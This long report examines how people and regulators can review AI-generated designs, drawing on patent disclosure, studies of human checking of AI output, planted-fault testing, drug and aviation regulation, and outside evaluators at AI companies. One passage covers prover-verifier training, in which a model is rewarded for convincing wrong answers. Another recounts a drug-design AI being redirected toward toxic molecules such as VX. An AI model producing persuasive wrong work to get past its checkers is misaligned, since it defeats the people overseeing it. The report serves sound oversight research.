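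For a safety review, the rule should require a person to trace each reported fault to a place in the file because, according to the review article *Vibe Coding* (2026), AI is better at finding bugs than at establishing which of its findings are real. The reviewer should also write down her own concerns before she opens the AI's list. In experiments cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), people relied less on wrong AI answers when they had to work on the task first, though this took more effort.

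### Who reads patents

People have been reading patents for more than two centuries, and a few researchers have asked readers what they gain from them. In October 2010, Ouellette emailed a survey to 1,078 nanotechnology researchers, most of whom had published in leading journals. She analysed 211 responses, about three-quarters of them from academic laboratories.

Of these, 64% had read at least part of someone else's patent for their research. Among those who had looked for technical information, 60% found something useful. Only 38% of the patent readers said yes when she asked whether they or another researcher could recreate the inventions without further information, and many of those added "sometimes". One reader complained that reading a patent "made you want to pull your teeth". Among the researchers who had never read a patent, 86% thought patents contained nothing useful to them.

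The response rate was only 20%, and nanotechnologists can find most advances in journals, so the figures may not apply to industrial engineers. One industry researcher trusted patents more than papers, because academics leave out essential steps to stay ahead of rivals. *Who reads patents?* (Ouellette, 2017), a later survey across several fields, found that biotechnology and chemistry researchers turn to patents for technical information more than others do. Few researchers in either survey avoided reading patents for legal reasons, although lawyers had long worried that they would, because a company that knowingly infringes a patent can owe triple damages.

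For a deployment rule, the gap between 60% and 38% is the most useful result. A reader can learn something from a document that is too incomplete to rebuild the invention from, so asking reviewers whether they found a file helpful would be a mistake. The researchers' complaints about legal jargon are easier to address because a safety reviewer, unlike a scientist reading a patent, can refuse approval until the developer rewrites the file.

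### How well people check AI's work

Most experiments on checking AI output are about software, where researchers can easily tell whether the work was right. A consistent finding is that people judge their own performance badly. *Waypoint* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who wrote code with an AI assistant produced more security vulnerabilities but rated their code as more secure. It also cites a study by the research organisation METR in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. That study used the tools of early 2025, and newer ones may well save time. But the programmers' mistake about their own speed is a reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that her review was thorough.

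According to *Waypoint*, explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not they are correct, while giving sources can help people decide when to trust them. Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more hopeful result in five experiments, summarised in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). They treated over-reliance as the result of people weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, and found that people engaged more with the task when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. A survey by Fok and Weld, also cited there, concluded that explanations help only insofar as they let people verify the answer.

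These results are consistent with each other if a typical explanation is easier to believe than to check. A reviewer who reads "The seventh strut prevents twisting" may accept it without checking. If the developer also stated how far removing the strut would lower the natural frequency, and cited the page with the calculation, the reviewer could check the claim in ten minutes. A rule could require every important number in the file to cite the test or calculation behind it.

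Reviewers also tend to look deeper only after something seems wrong. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes a study of 22 professional analysts who checked data analyses by an AI. They first checked what the AI had done. When something looked wrong, they then checked whether the results made sense. An error that produces a plausible result could therefore escape the second check.

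Running the product doesn't reliably expose such errors either. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of people who build software with AI, describes faults that a working demonstration didn't reveal, including outdated packages and a repair that silently turned off the checks on users' input. Only participants who set aside time to read the code caught them, and one participant skipped a careful review after reading a confidently worded summary. These are the participants' own accounts, so they can't establish how common such faults are. But they are a good reason to require reviewers to read the file as well as watch the bracket hold a pump.

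### Training AI systems to write for a checker

Developers could also make checking easier by training AI systems to produce work that people can follow. In an early experiment, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to solve grade-school mathematics problems and gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024).

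When the team rewarded the model only for correct answers, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. The team then trained it against a much smaller model, the verifier, which predicted whether a solution was correct. In its honest role, the large model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In a separate role, it was rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, to train the verifier to catch them. As training went on, the contractors judged the honest solutions faster and more accurately. Training a model to produce convincing wrong answers can also make those answers harder for people to catch.

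*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee avoided this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, keeping the same answer. In their tests, the solver alone got 57.0% right and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right, while a single model trained to do both jobs got 22.3%.

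They used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check, so this is still only a promising idea. But it suggests a sensible way to prepare a design file, in which the design program looks for the best bracket and a separate system writes the file without being allowed to change the shape. That would keep the design from getting worse just to make it easier to describe. It wouldn't help if neither people nor the design program could explain the shape.

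Kirchner and colleagues also offer rule-makers a practical way to measure legibility. They counted how often the contractors judged solutions correctly in a fixed time, rather than asking them whether the solutions seemed clear.

### Whether checking is easier than designing

Any review system depends on experts being able to check a design they couldn't have produced themselves. People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how far experts can do this.

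Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that people can't inspect designs from an AI much more capable than they are and determine whether the results will be good. He reasons that such an AI considers options people would never think of, and that its designs have effects in a world people only partly understand. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with correct drawings, they couldn't work out why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they don't know.

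Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He appeals to practical experience in research and development, where he thinks "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives no examples there, but Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, mentions Sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve and almost no time to check.

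Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, disagrees, using much more ordinary examples. He thinks that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the refrigerator or the desk chair, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was worse than it needed to be in some way he hadn't noticed. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. In the comments, he adds the case of a product that works only if 100 workers all do their jobs correctly. If it fails, a worker may not be able to tell, even afterwards, whether his own part was to blame.

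One commenter replied that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't appreciated. Neither he nor Wentworth had counted cases, so this part of the dispute rests on impressions. Wentworth's examples are also less worrying for a safety reviewer than for a shopper, because the reviewer only has to make sure that a desk chair won't collapse, not that it is as comfortable as it could be.

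People in the thirteenth century couldn't have explained an air conditioner, but they could have felt the cold air and confirmed that it worked. They couldn't have discovered what its refrigerant might do to the atmosphere. Engineers in the twentieth century had the same problem. When manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, chemists knew their exact structure, factories could make them reliably, and tests showed that they didn't burn or poison people. The refrigerants would have passed every test for description, rebuilding and performance, but nobody had thought to ask how they would affect the atmosphere. Scientists realised only in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer.

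Christiano's view fits designs whose requirements people can write down in full and test quickly, such as a digital circuit that must multiply two numbers, a molecule that must block one enzyme in a test tube, or a bracket that must have a certain stiffness. It doesn't matter how strange the design is, as long as the measurement covers everything people need from it. Yudkowsky and Wentworth have a stronger case where harm may appear only after years or in unusual combinations, as with a drug taken for life or a controller for a whole chemical plant.

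Some properties of software are easy to check and others are hard. Wei says that anyone can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram works, although building it takes a team years. A visitor can see whether the photographs load, but not whether the site is leaking passwords. Ruling out a leak requires showing that no input would cause one, whereas a single successful attack is enough to prove that the site can leak.

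Experiments with AI reviewers also give mixed results. *Broken by Default* (2026) examined 89 programs that AI models had written and a theorem prover had shown to be insecure. When asked to review their own programs, the models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable. This supports Christiano, since the models could evidently spot mistakes they had failed to avoid, but they missed about a fifth of the vulnerable programs. Because every program in the sample was vulnerable, the figure doesn't show how often the models would raise false alarms about secure code.

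Checking is much harder when the developer is trying to deceive the reviewer. Suppose the bracket's file contains 500 factual claims and the reviewer has time to check 50 at random. If the developer was careless and ten are wrong, she has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the developer falsified a single claim and got the rest right, her chance of finding it is 10%.

The reviewer can refuse designs she can't follow. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop running, but programmers can write programs that obviously stop, and a reviewer can insist on that kind. She can likewise reject a bracket with a strut that nobody can explain. Some of the designs she rejects would have been the best ones. Refusal also doesn't protect her against a design that looks clear but has a hidden flaw, because she won't know she has a reason to refuse it.

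### Planting faults

Regulators can measure how well a particular team checks a particular kind of design without settling this dispute in general. They can plant known faults in design files and count how many the team finds. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Researchers also use the method on AI reviewers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of several AI models matched only 56.7% of the planted errors, according to an automated comparison.

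For a deployment rule, the procedure could work like this:

1. The regulator collects files for designs that have already passed review and worked well in use.
2. Engineers who won't take part in the review insert faults and keep a sealed list of them. They leave some files unchanged.
3. The team reviews all the files with the same hours, tools and disciplines that it would have in a real review.
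4. Other engineers, who don't know which team wrote the reports, compare them with the list and count both the faults found and the false alarms.

The unchanged files are essential, because a team that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The pass mark should depend on how many bad designs the regulator can tolerate. Suppose 10 of every 100 bracket files have a serious fault. Reviewers who find 80% of the faulty files would reject eight and approve the other two along with the 90 good ones, so about 2% of approved brackets would have a serious fault. To get this down to 1%, reviewers would have to find about 91% of the faulty files.

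Suppose the regulator accepts a team that finds 80% of serious faults, because every bracket will also go through a load test. It prepares 30 files, plants 40 serious faults in 20 of them and leaves the other ten unchanged. A pass mark of 32 out of 40 would be too low, because a team whose true rate is only 75% would often reach it by luck. If the pass mark is 37, a team whose true rate is 80% will pass only about 3% of the time, so the regulator can be fairly sure that a team that passes has a true rate above 80%. This assumes that the faults are about equally hard to find and that finding one doesn't help with the others.

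Good teams would often miss this mark, though. A team that finds 90% of faults in the long run would reach 37 only about 42% of the time. With 100 planted faults, the equivalent mark is 87, and the same team would pass about 88% of the time. Larger tests are fairer but take more of the reviewers' time. Three reviewers who each spend eight hours per file on 30 files already need 720 hours, or 18 working weeks for one person.

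Suppose the team gets these results:

| Kind of fault | Example | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | Heat treatment 100°C too cool | 10 | 10 |
| Contradiction | Drawing and strength calculation use different alloys | 10 | 9 |
| Evidence doesn't fit the request | Fatigue test used a lighter pump than the approval would allow | 10 | 9 |
| Unsafe design, consistent file | Natural frequency close to the motor's speed | 10 | 6 |

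The team found 34 faults, or 85%, and fails the test. It also raised one false alarm in the ten unchanged files, which is acceptable. The last row matters more than the total because it shows that the team is good at finding mistakes in the paperwork but much worse at finding dangerous designs that the paperwork describes correctly. Ten faults are too few to measure this precisely (six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%), but the regulator has a good idea of what to fix.

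The regulator could add a vibration specialist to the team, or require every file to list the bracket's natural frequencies next to the speeds at which the motor runs. It would then repeat the test with new files and new faults. If the team finds 38 of the 40 faults, it passes. To learn whether the specialist or the new list made the difference, the regulator could give the old and new versions of the files to two similar teams. The difference in their scores would measure how much more legible the new version is, just as the contractors' accuracy measured the legibility of the mathematics solutions.

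A second reviewer helps less than if the two reviewers' errors were independent, because some faults are hard for everyone. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults independently, both will miss only 4%. But suppose that neither reviewer can spot ten out of 100 faults from the file, and that each independently finds 80 of the other 90. Each still misses 20%, but together they miss about 11. A second structural engineer is therefore likely to add less than someone from another discipline, who may be able to see some of those ten.

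Scores from a formal test will also be too high if reviewers look harder than usual. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) encouraged and paid its participants to distrust the AI, to measure whether they could find flaws at all. A formal test encourages much the same distrust. Real faults are also rarer than planted ones. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading an engineering file is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved 50 good bracket designs in a row may well become less careful too.

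To measure everyday performance, the regulator should occasionally plant a fault in a team's normal work without telling the team. If the team reviews 200 files a year and one in 20 has a planted fault, it will take four years to collect 40 results, so the regulator would have to combine results from several teams. It would also need a reliable way to withdraw these files so that nobody builds a bracket with a planted fault.

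Engineers can only plant kinds of faults they know about, and nobody in 1930 would have planted damage to the ozone layer. Testing reviewers on old failures that surprised everyone can partly make up for this. For example, the regulator could take the file for Thompson's evolved circuit as it stood before he tried it on other chips, remove the names, and give it to reviewers who have never heard of the circuit. It could then count how many ask what happens on another chip or in a warmer room.

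## Who reviews the file, and what keeps it truthful

A review team that finds 90% of planted faults can still approve a dangerous bracket if the developer has left a failed fatigue test out of the file. Patent offices have the same problem, because applicants know far more about their inventions than examiners do. The patent system still exposes some bad disclosures, mainly because other companies profit from doing so.

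### A few days for each application

A mid-grade US patent examiner gets about 19 to 35 hours per application, depending on the technology, according to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025). The most senior examiners must work 1.45 times as fast, which leaves them roughly 13 to 24 hours. In that time, examiners at both levels read the specification, search earlier publications, write their objections and deal with the applicant's replies.

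Patent examiners often give disclosure the least attention. Stanford Law School's *Patent Law's Disclosure Standards and AI* reports that examiners under time pressure tend to put novelty and obviousness first. Supervisors check some of the work, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that their reviews probably overstate how well examiners meet the patent office's standards.

US courts presume that a granted patent is valid. A challenger who says that the specification doesn't teach the invention must prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. Inter partes review, the cheaper Patent Office procedure that challengers use most, doesn't allow arguments about disclosure. Post-grant review does, but only in the first nine months after the patent is granted.

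Challenging a patent is easier in Europe, where anyone can file an opposition within nine months of grant for less than €1,000. Insufficient disclosure is one of the permitted grounds. The patents on the furnace lining and the waste pit had both passed examination, and both were revoked because an opponent kept contesting them.

Opponents pay to challenge a patent because it blocks their business. Spending €100,000 on lawyers is sensible if revocation lets a company sell a product worth millions. Most patents threaten nobody's business, so no opponent checks them. Mark Lemley argued in a 2001 article that this is a reasonable way to run a patent office, since a bad patent that nobody enforces does little harm, and it is cheaper to examine closely only the few that end up in court. That argument fails for a rule on deploying AI-generated designs, because a bracket that holds a pump over people's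 heads can injure them even if no competitor cares about it.

### Paying for opponents

A rival bracket maker would gain something if the regulator refused the coral-shaped bracket, but less than Sanofi gained by defeating Amgen's patents, because an approval doesn't stop the rival from selling its own brackets. The rival also can't find mistakes in a file it isn't allowed to read. Giving rivals a formal role could also encourage false alarms. Makers of brand-name drugs have often petitioned the FDA with safety concerns about cheaper copies, and the agency has rejected the great majority of these petitions. A deployment rule therefore needs challengers who have no product to sell.

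The simplest way to have the file challenged is to pay a second team to argue against approval. Who chooses that team matters a great deal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally picks and pays its own auditor. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. The researchers then assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories reduced their pollution. A regulator could copy this arrangement by charging developers a fee and choosing the second team itself.

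Bounties are another option. Price and Rai (2021), in *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning*, mention an earlier proposal to reward outsiders who validate medical algorithms or expose flaws in them. For brackets, a bounty would have to exceed $500,000 to make a search worthwhile. In the example with planted faults, about 2% of approved brackets had a serious fault, so an engineer who would spot such a fault four times out of five has a 1.6% chance of being paid for work worth $8,000 (80 hours on a file at $100 an hour). The bounty would have to be higher still if the faults that survive a first review are the hardest to see. Bounties make more sense for people who come across a fault while doing other work, such as the technician who saw the test bracket crack.

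Insurers have their own money at risk. Price and Rai suggest that a car insurer could refuse to cover a self-driving car until the manufacturer disclosed data about its algorithms. They also worry that drivers might then move to insurers who ask fewer questions. A legal minimum for what every insurer must ask to see would reduce that problem, which compulsory insurance wouldn't solve.

### Liability for what the file leaves out

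US patent law punishes some omissions but not others. If an applicant deliberately withholds information that would have led the examiner to reject a claim, courts can refuse to enforce any part of the patent. Section 112(a) also requires inventors to describe the best way they know to carry out the invention, but since 2011 a patent owner can't lose the patent for failing to do so, so an applicant now risks very little by keeping that method secret.

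A deployment rule should make developers liable for any relevant information they knew and left out. The less likely they are to be caught, the larger the penalty has to be. If hiding a failed test saves a developer $2 million and is discovered one time in ten, the fine has to exceed $20 million for disclosure to be cheaper on average.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how much can depend on one omission. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about when the software would operate. As a result, the agency's document on pilot training and the manuals of US airlines left MCAS out. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

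Liability for known problems also gives developers a reason not to look for any. The rule can counter this by requiring the most important tests and making developers register every other test before they run it, as researchers do with clinical trials. If a registered fatigue test then had no result in the file, a reviewer would know to ask why.

### Publish the file or keep it confidential

Secrecy, the inventor's alternative to a patent, is most effective when competitors can't tell from the product how it was made. Price and Rai point out that machine-learning models can be very hard to reverse-engineer, so secrecy may protect them for a long time. The bracket is a mixed case, because any competitor who buys one can scan its shape but can't see the heat treatment. Its developer would willingly submit the drawing but be vague about the heat treatment.

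When disclosure is compulsory, a developer can't withhold the file and can protect trade secrets only by making it vague. Confidential review removes that motive, because competitors never see the file. However, the developer still has a motive to hide failed tests from the reviewer.

Confidentiality limits how many people can read the file, whereas publication lets any expert look for errors and helps others build on the work. Heidi Williams, whose research Price and Rai cite, found that genes the public Human Genome Project sequenced and immediately released led to more later research and more products than genes the company Celera kept behind contracts and trade secrecy.

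A reasonable compromise would be to publish the approved range, the test results, the known weaknesses and the name of the person who vouched for the file. Detailed manufacturing instructions could stay confidential for a few years, but maintenance engineers would need them from the start and would have a duty not to share them.

Some files should never become public. In 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reported that they had changed an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of penalising them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, though nobody made any of them. A file that passes the enablement test is most dangerous for designs like these, because it lets a competent stranger make them.

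For decades, the US Patent Office has been able to order an inventor to keep an application secret if a defence agency concludes that publishing it would harm national security. About 6,000 of these orders are in force. The office still examines the application but doesn't grant the patent while the order lasts, and the inventor can claim compensation. Under a deployment rule, reviewers could likewise examine a dangerous design without publishing it. Since so few people would be allowed to read the file, testing them on planted faults would matter more than usual.

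### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Two AI companies began testing confidential review in late 2026, although it covers their AI systems and not what those systems design. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gave a team from METR access much like an employee's. According to terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

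A METR report in November had looser terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. A committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full text. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential.

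OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes it as much more restrictive than the promised access.

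All of this is voluntary. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. A rule for AI-generated designs could give reviewers the same right to tell the public what they had to leave out and how much it mattered. It should also name in advance everyone who may read the full file, so that the argument between Anthropic and the committee isn't repeated for each design.

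### How drug and aircraft regulators do it

Some regulators already read confidential files before a product goes into use. An application to sell a new drug in the United States describes the molecule, how the factory makes and tests it, the animal studies and the trials in patients. The FDA inspects factories and repeats the company's analyses using the raw data on individual patients, but it seldom runs its own experiments.

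The agency wants "substantial evidence" that the drug works, but the company doesn't have to know why. If nobody knows the mechanism, the company has to state that on the label, much as the bracket's drawing includes a note that the seventh strut's purpose is unknown.

The FDA published its main guidance on AI evidence for drugs as a draft in January 2025. It covers AI models that produce information about safety, effectiveness or quality, such as a model that predicts which patients can safely go home after a dose. The company should state the question the model is used to answer and the model's exact role, then assess the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how bad a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence the company needs that the model is credible. In January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart published ten general principles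 for using AI in drug development.

Because the draft leaves out drug discovery, a molecule that an AI system designed faces the same trials as any other. This is sensible because the trials test the molecule itself and every new drug goes through them, whereas many brackets go into machines without any outside review.

The FAA's files are closer to what a rule for brackets would need. To get a new type of airliner approved, a manufacturer must supply the drawings and specifications that define it, and the dimensions, materials and processes that determine its strength. The structure must withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service. The manufacturer can show this by calculation only if experience with similar structures has shown the method to be reliable. Otherwise, it must test the structure. The Japan Patent Office sets nearly the same condition for AI predictions. A coral-shaped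 wing bracket would probably fail the FAA's condition and have to be tested.

Aviation regulators also require more explanation than the FDA does. The manufacturer has to work out how each important system could fail and what would follow, and show that failures that could destroy the aircraft are extremely improbable. For critical software, the usual industry standard requires engineers to trace the code back to written requirements. The pump controller couldn't meet that standard in the ordinary way, because nobody wrote its 1,313 numbers to satisfy a particular requirement.

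| | Main contents of the file | Main tests | Explanation of why it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patent | Specification and claims | Usually none | Not required |
| New drug (FDA) | Structure, manufacturing, animal and human studies | Trials by the company, with raw data for the FDA | Not required, but the label must say if it is unknown |
| Airliner (FAA) | Drawings, materials, processes, safety analyses | Load and flight tests, or proven calculations | Partly, through analysis of failures |
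| High-risk AI system (EU) | Design choices, data, accuracy, risk management | Tests by the provider | Reasons for the main design choices |

Neither agency can check everything itself. The FAA lets qualified employees of the manufacturer approve much of the technical work on its behalf. This saves public money, but it depends heavily on those employees being willing to report bad news about their own company.

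### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires more explanation of reasons than the other three do. Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, it must document the system's logic, the main design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them, the source of the training data, and how it tested the system. These rules could cover a controller like the pump's if it were a safety component in, for example, a public water supply.

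For most stand-alone systems, though, nobody outside the company has to read the file first. The provider assesses its own compliance, keeps the documents for ten years and hands them over if the authorities ask. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

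Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties to document how they trained and tested the model, and to give this information to the EU's AI Office on request. If the bracket's design program runs on such a model, there is a file about the model, but it contains no information about the bracket.

### Price and Rai's proposal

Price and Rai come closest to asking a product regulator to do what patent law does badly. They want machine-learning developers in medicine to disclose more, chiefly so that scientists can learn from what the models find. In theory, the Patent Office could require applicants to deposit their training data and trained models, but Price and Rai doubt that it will. They also think a duty to keep the disclosure up to date would need a new law that Congress probably won't pass.

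In 2016 Congress gave the FDA authority over software that recommends treatments when doctors can't independently understand the basis for the recommendation. Price and Rai argue that the agency could use this authority to demand the training data and source code. Rai's research had found that it wasn't doing so.

Price and Rai also saw an opportunity in a voluntary programme that the FDA was then piloting. Companies with a good record in software development would get their products to market faster and could update them often, in return for continuous monitoring. Price and Rai would also have required each company to disclose its training data, its changes to the algorithm and its performance after a fixed period. The FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that it would need new legislation to run such a scheme.

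Other scholars had doubted that the FDA would take on this role. Price and Rai quote Sherkow and Scott, who say the agency is "legally prohibited" from making companies disclose confidential clinical trial information and "culturally unwilling" to do so. Price and Rai dispute the legal claim but accept that the politics are difficult. The objection is about public disclosure, so it applies much less to confidential review.

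Their central idea also applies to the bracket, although they wrote about AI as a component. A risk regulator can refuse permission to sell a product and ask for new information as long as it is in use, whereas a patent office loses most of its influence once it grants a patent.

### How many designs reviewers can handle

The US Patent Office had 8,599 examiners for inventions at the end of fiscal 2024, and they spent about 73% of their time examining, according to USPTO's *Patent Stats* (2025). At 2,080 paid hours a year each, that comes to about 13 million hours of examining a year, which still isn't enough to examine every application promptly. The office received about 475,000 new applications in fiscal 2025 and ended the year with some 788,000 waiting for a first examination.

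In the earlier example, three reviewers each had eight hours for a bracket file, or 24 hours in total. At that rate, if 10,000 engineers each submitted one AI-produced design a week, reviewing their files would take about 12.5 million hours a year, nearly as many as all US patent examiners provide. A program that returns two hundred brackets overnight would create 4,800 hours of work, or more than three years for one reviewer.

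Deeper reviews take far more time. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 1,100 hours. At that rate, all the Patent Office's examiners together could complete about 12,000 reviews a year.

If reviewers treat every design separately, their work grows in proportion to the number of designs. Checking how designs interact makes it grow faster. The bracket and the variable-speed controller were each safe alone but not together, and a plant with 100 approved designs has 4,950 possible pairs. Most pairs don't interact, but someone has to know which ones do.

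Reviewing designs as a family can reduce review time. Suppose the two hundred brackets differ only in the length of their struts, and a formula predicts the strength and natural frequency of each. Reviewers could spend 60 hours checking the formula and its limits, then half an hour on each bracket, for a total of 160 hours instead of 4,800. Without a reliable formula, a family submission would have the same flaw as Amgen's claim. Charging developers for review time would also help, because they would then pick their best bracket before submitting anything.

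### Risk tiers

Even with those savings, a regulator would have to give most designs very little attention. It should decide which ones by asking how much harm a failure would do and how far the design departs from others with a good record. Suppose it receives 100,000 designs a year and sorts them like this:

| Tier | Example | Designs | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Ordinary-looking bracket for a garden pump | 80,000 | 24 hours for a random 1 in 100 | 19,200 |
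| Medium | Coral-shaped bracket for a pump above a walkway | 18,000 | 24 hours each, plus a load test | 432,000 |
| High | Controller for the cooling of a chemical reactor | 2,000 | 300 hours each, with a rebuild and a paid challenger | 600,000 |

The reviews would take about 1.05 million hours in total, compared with 2.4 million if every design got 24 hours. If its reviewers spent as many hours examining as Patent Office examiners do, the regulator would need about 700 of them instead of 1,600. The most dangerous designs would also get more than twelve times as much review time as they would under the 24-hour rule.

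Choosing the tier by similarity to older products is risky. In the US, a company can sell many medical devices after showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The DePuy ASR, a metal-on-metal hip joint, reached US patients this way without a clinical trial, and DePuy recalled it in 2010 after too many had failed early. Small differences can also add up when each new product only has to resemble the last one. For AI-produced designs, the regulator should compare each new bracket with one that somebody has tested, not with the latest one approved.

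Developers will also be tempted to describe their designs as low-risk. If auditors check one file in 100 and notice four out of five false descriptions, a developer who lies has a 0.8% chance of getting caught. If the false label saves a $3,600 review fee, the fine would have to exceed $450,000 to deter a developer who considers only the money. A small workshop couldn't pay that. It would be more practical to audit one file in five from any developer caught once, and to suspend its other low-tier approvals until reviewers have checked them.

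## A worked review: chips designed with AI

Two chip projects are documented well enough to review using these steps. Google trained an AI system to arrange components on its processors, and outside researchers have spent years testing whether it works as well as Google says. Engineers at Princeton University used AI to design radio chips with metal patterns that look random. Neither group submitted a file to a safety reviewer, so this review uses their published papers instead.

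### Google's placement method

A computer chip consists of dozens of blocks. Each block can contain hundreds of large components, called macros, and a huge number of tiny logic gates. Someone has to decide where the macros go, and a poor arrangement makes the wires longer and the chip slower. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., *Nature*, 2021) reported that an AI system could place the macros in under six hours, with results "superior or comparable" to those of human engineers, who needed months.

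The system places macros on a grid one at a time. Another program then roughly positions the gates, and the system receives a score based on estimated wire length, wire crowding and component density. Over many attempts, it learns which arrangements score well. The team first trained it for 48 hours on up to 20 other blocks, a step called pre-training, and then for up to six hours on the block it had to place.

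Mirhoseini and colleagues compared the methods on five blocks from Google's AI processor, the TPU. On one block, the slowest signal arrived 84 picoseconds late with the AI's placement, 136 with the engineers' and 374 with RePlAce, a leading academic program. On another, the AI's slowest signal was again the least late, but its delays totaled 170 nanoseconds, compared with 98 for the engineers' placement.

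### What outsiders could rebuild

Outsiders couldn't repeat this comparison because the TPU blocks are trade secrets. The team originally offered its code "upon reasonable request", according to Communications of the ACM, and Google put a version online in January 2022. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) report that this version included the parts that position the gates and calculate the score only as compiled programs, which people can run but not read. They also report that the code differed from Google's paper in how it recorded which components are connected. Igor Markov complains more broadly in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that Google's paper left out critical steps and most of the inputs.

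In patent terms, these are complaints about enablement. In their first test, published in 2023, Cheng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego concluded that Google's method did worse than both human experts and simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that the San Diego team had not run their method. They compared leaving out pre-training to testing AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, before it had seen a game of Go. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had co-written an earlier critical study that Google declined to publish. The San Diego team then repeated its tests with changes meant to answer the technical objections:

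| | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Up to 20 blocks | None | Google's pre-trained model, and the team's own |
| Processes collecting practice placements | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training time | Up to 6 hours per block | Too short, according to Google | Twice the recommended number of rounds |
| Chip technology | 7 nanometres or smaller | 45 and 12 nanometres | 45, 12 and 7 nanometres |

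The team kept eight graphics processors because Google's own researchers had recommended that set-up in a later paper.

The new tests covered three designs in three technologies. Simulated annealing got the best score in six of the nine cases, and versions of Google's system did in the other three. On the two larger designs, human experts beat Google's pre-trained model on the final measurements in five of six cases. For one design, Google's model used 21,507 processor-hours, 24 times annealing's 896. But the model did better than annealing on total signal delay in more than half of the cases.

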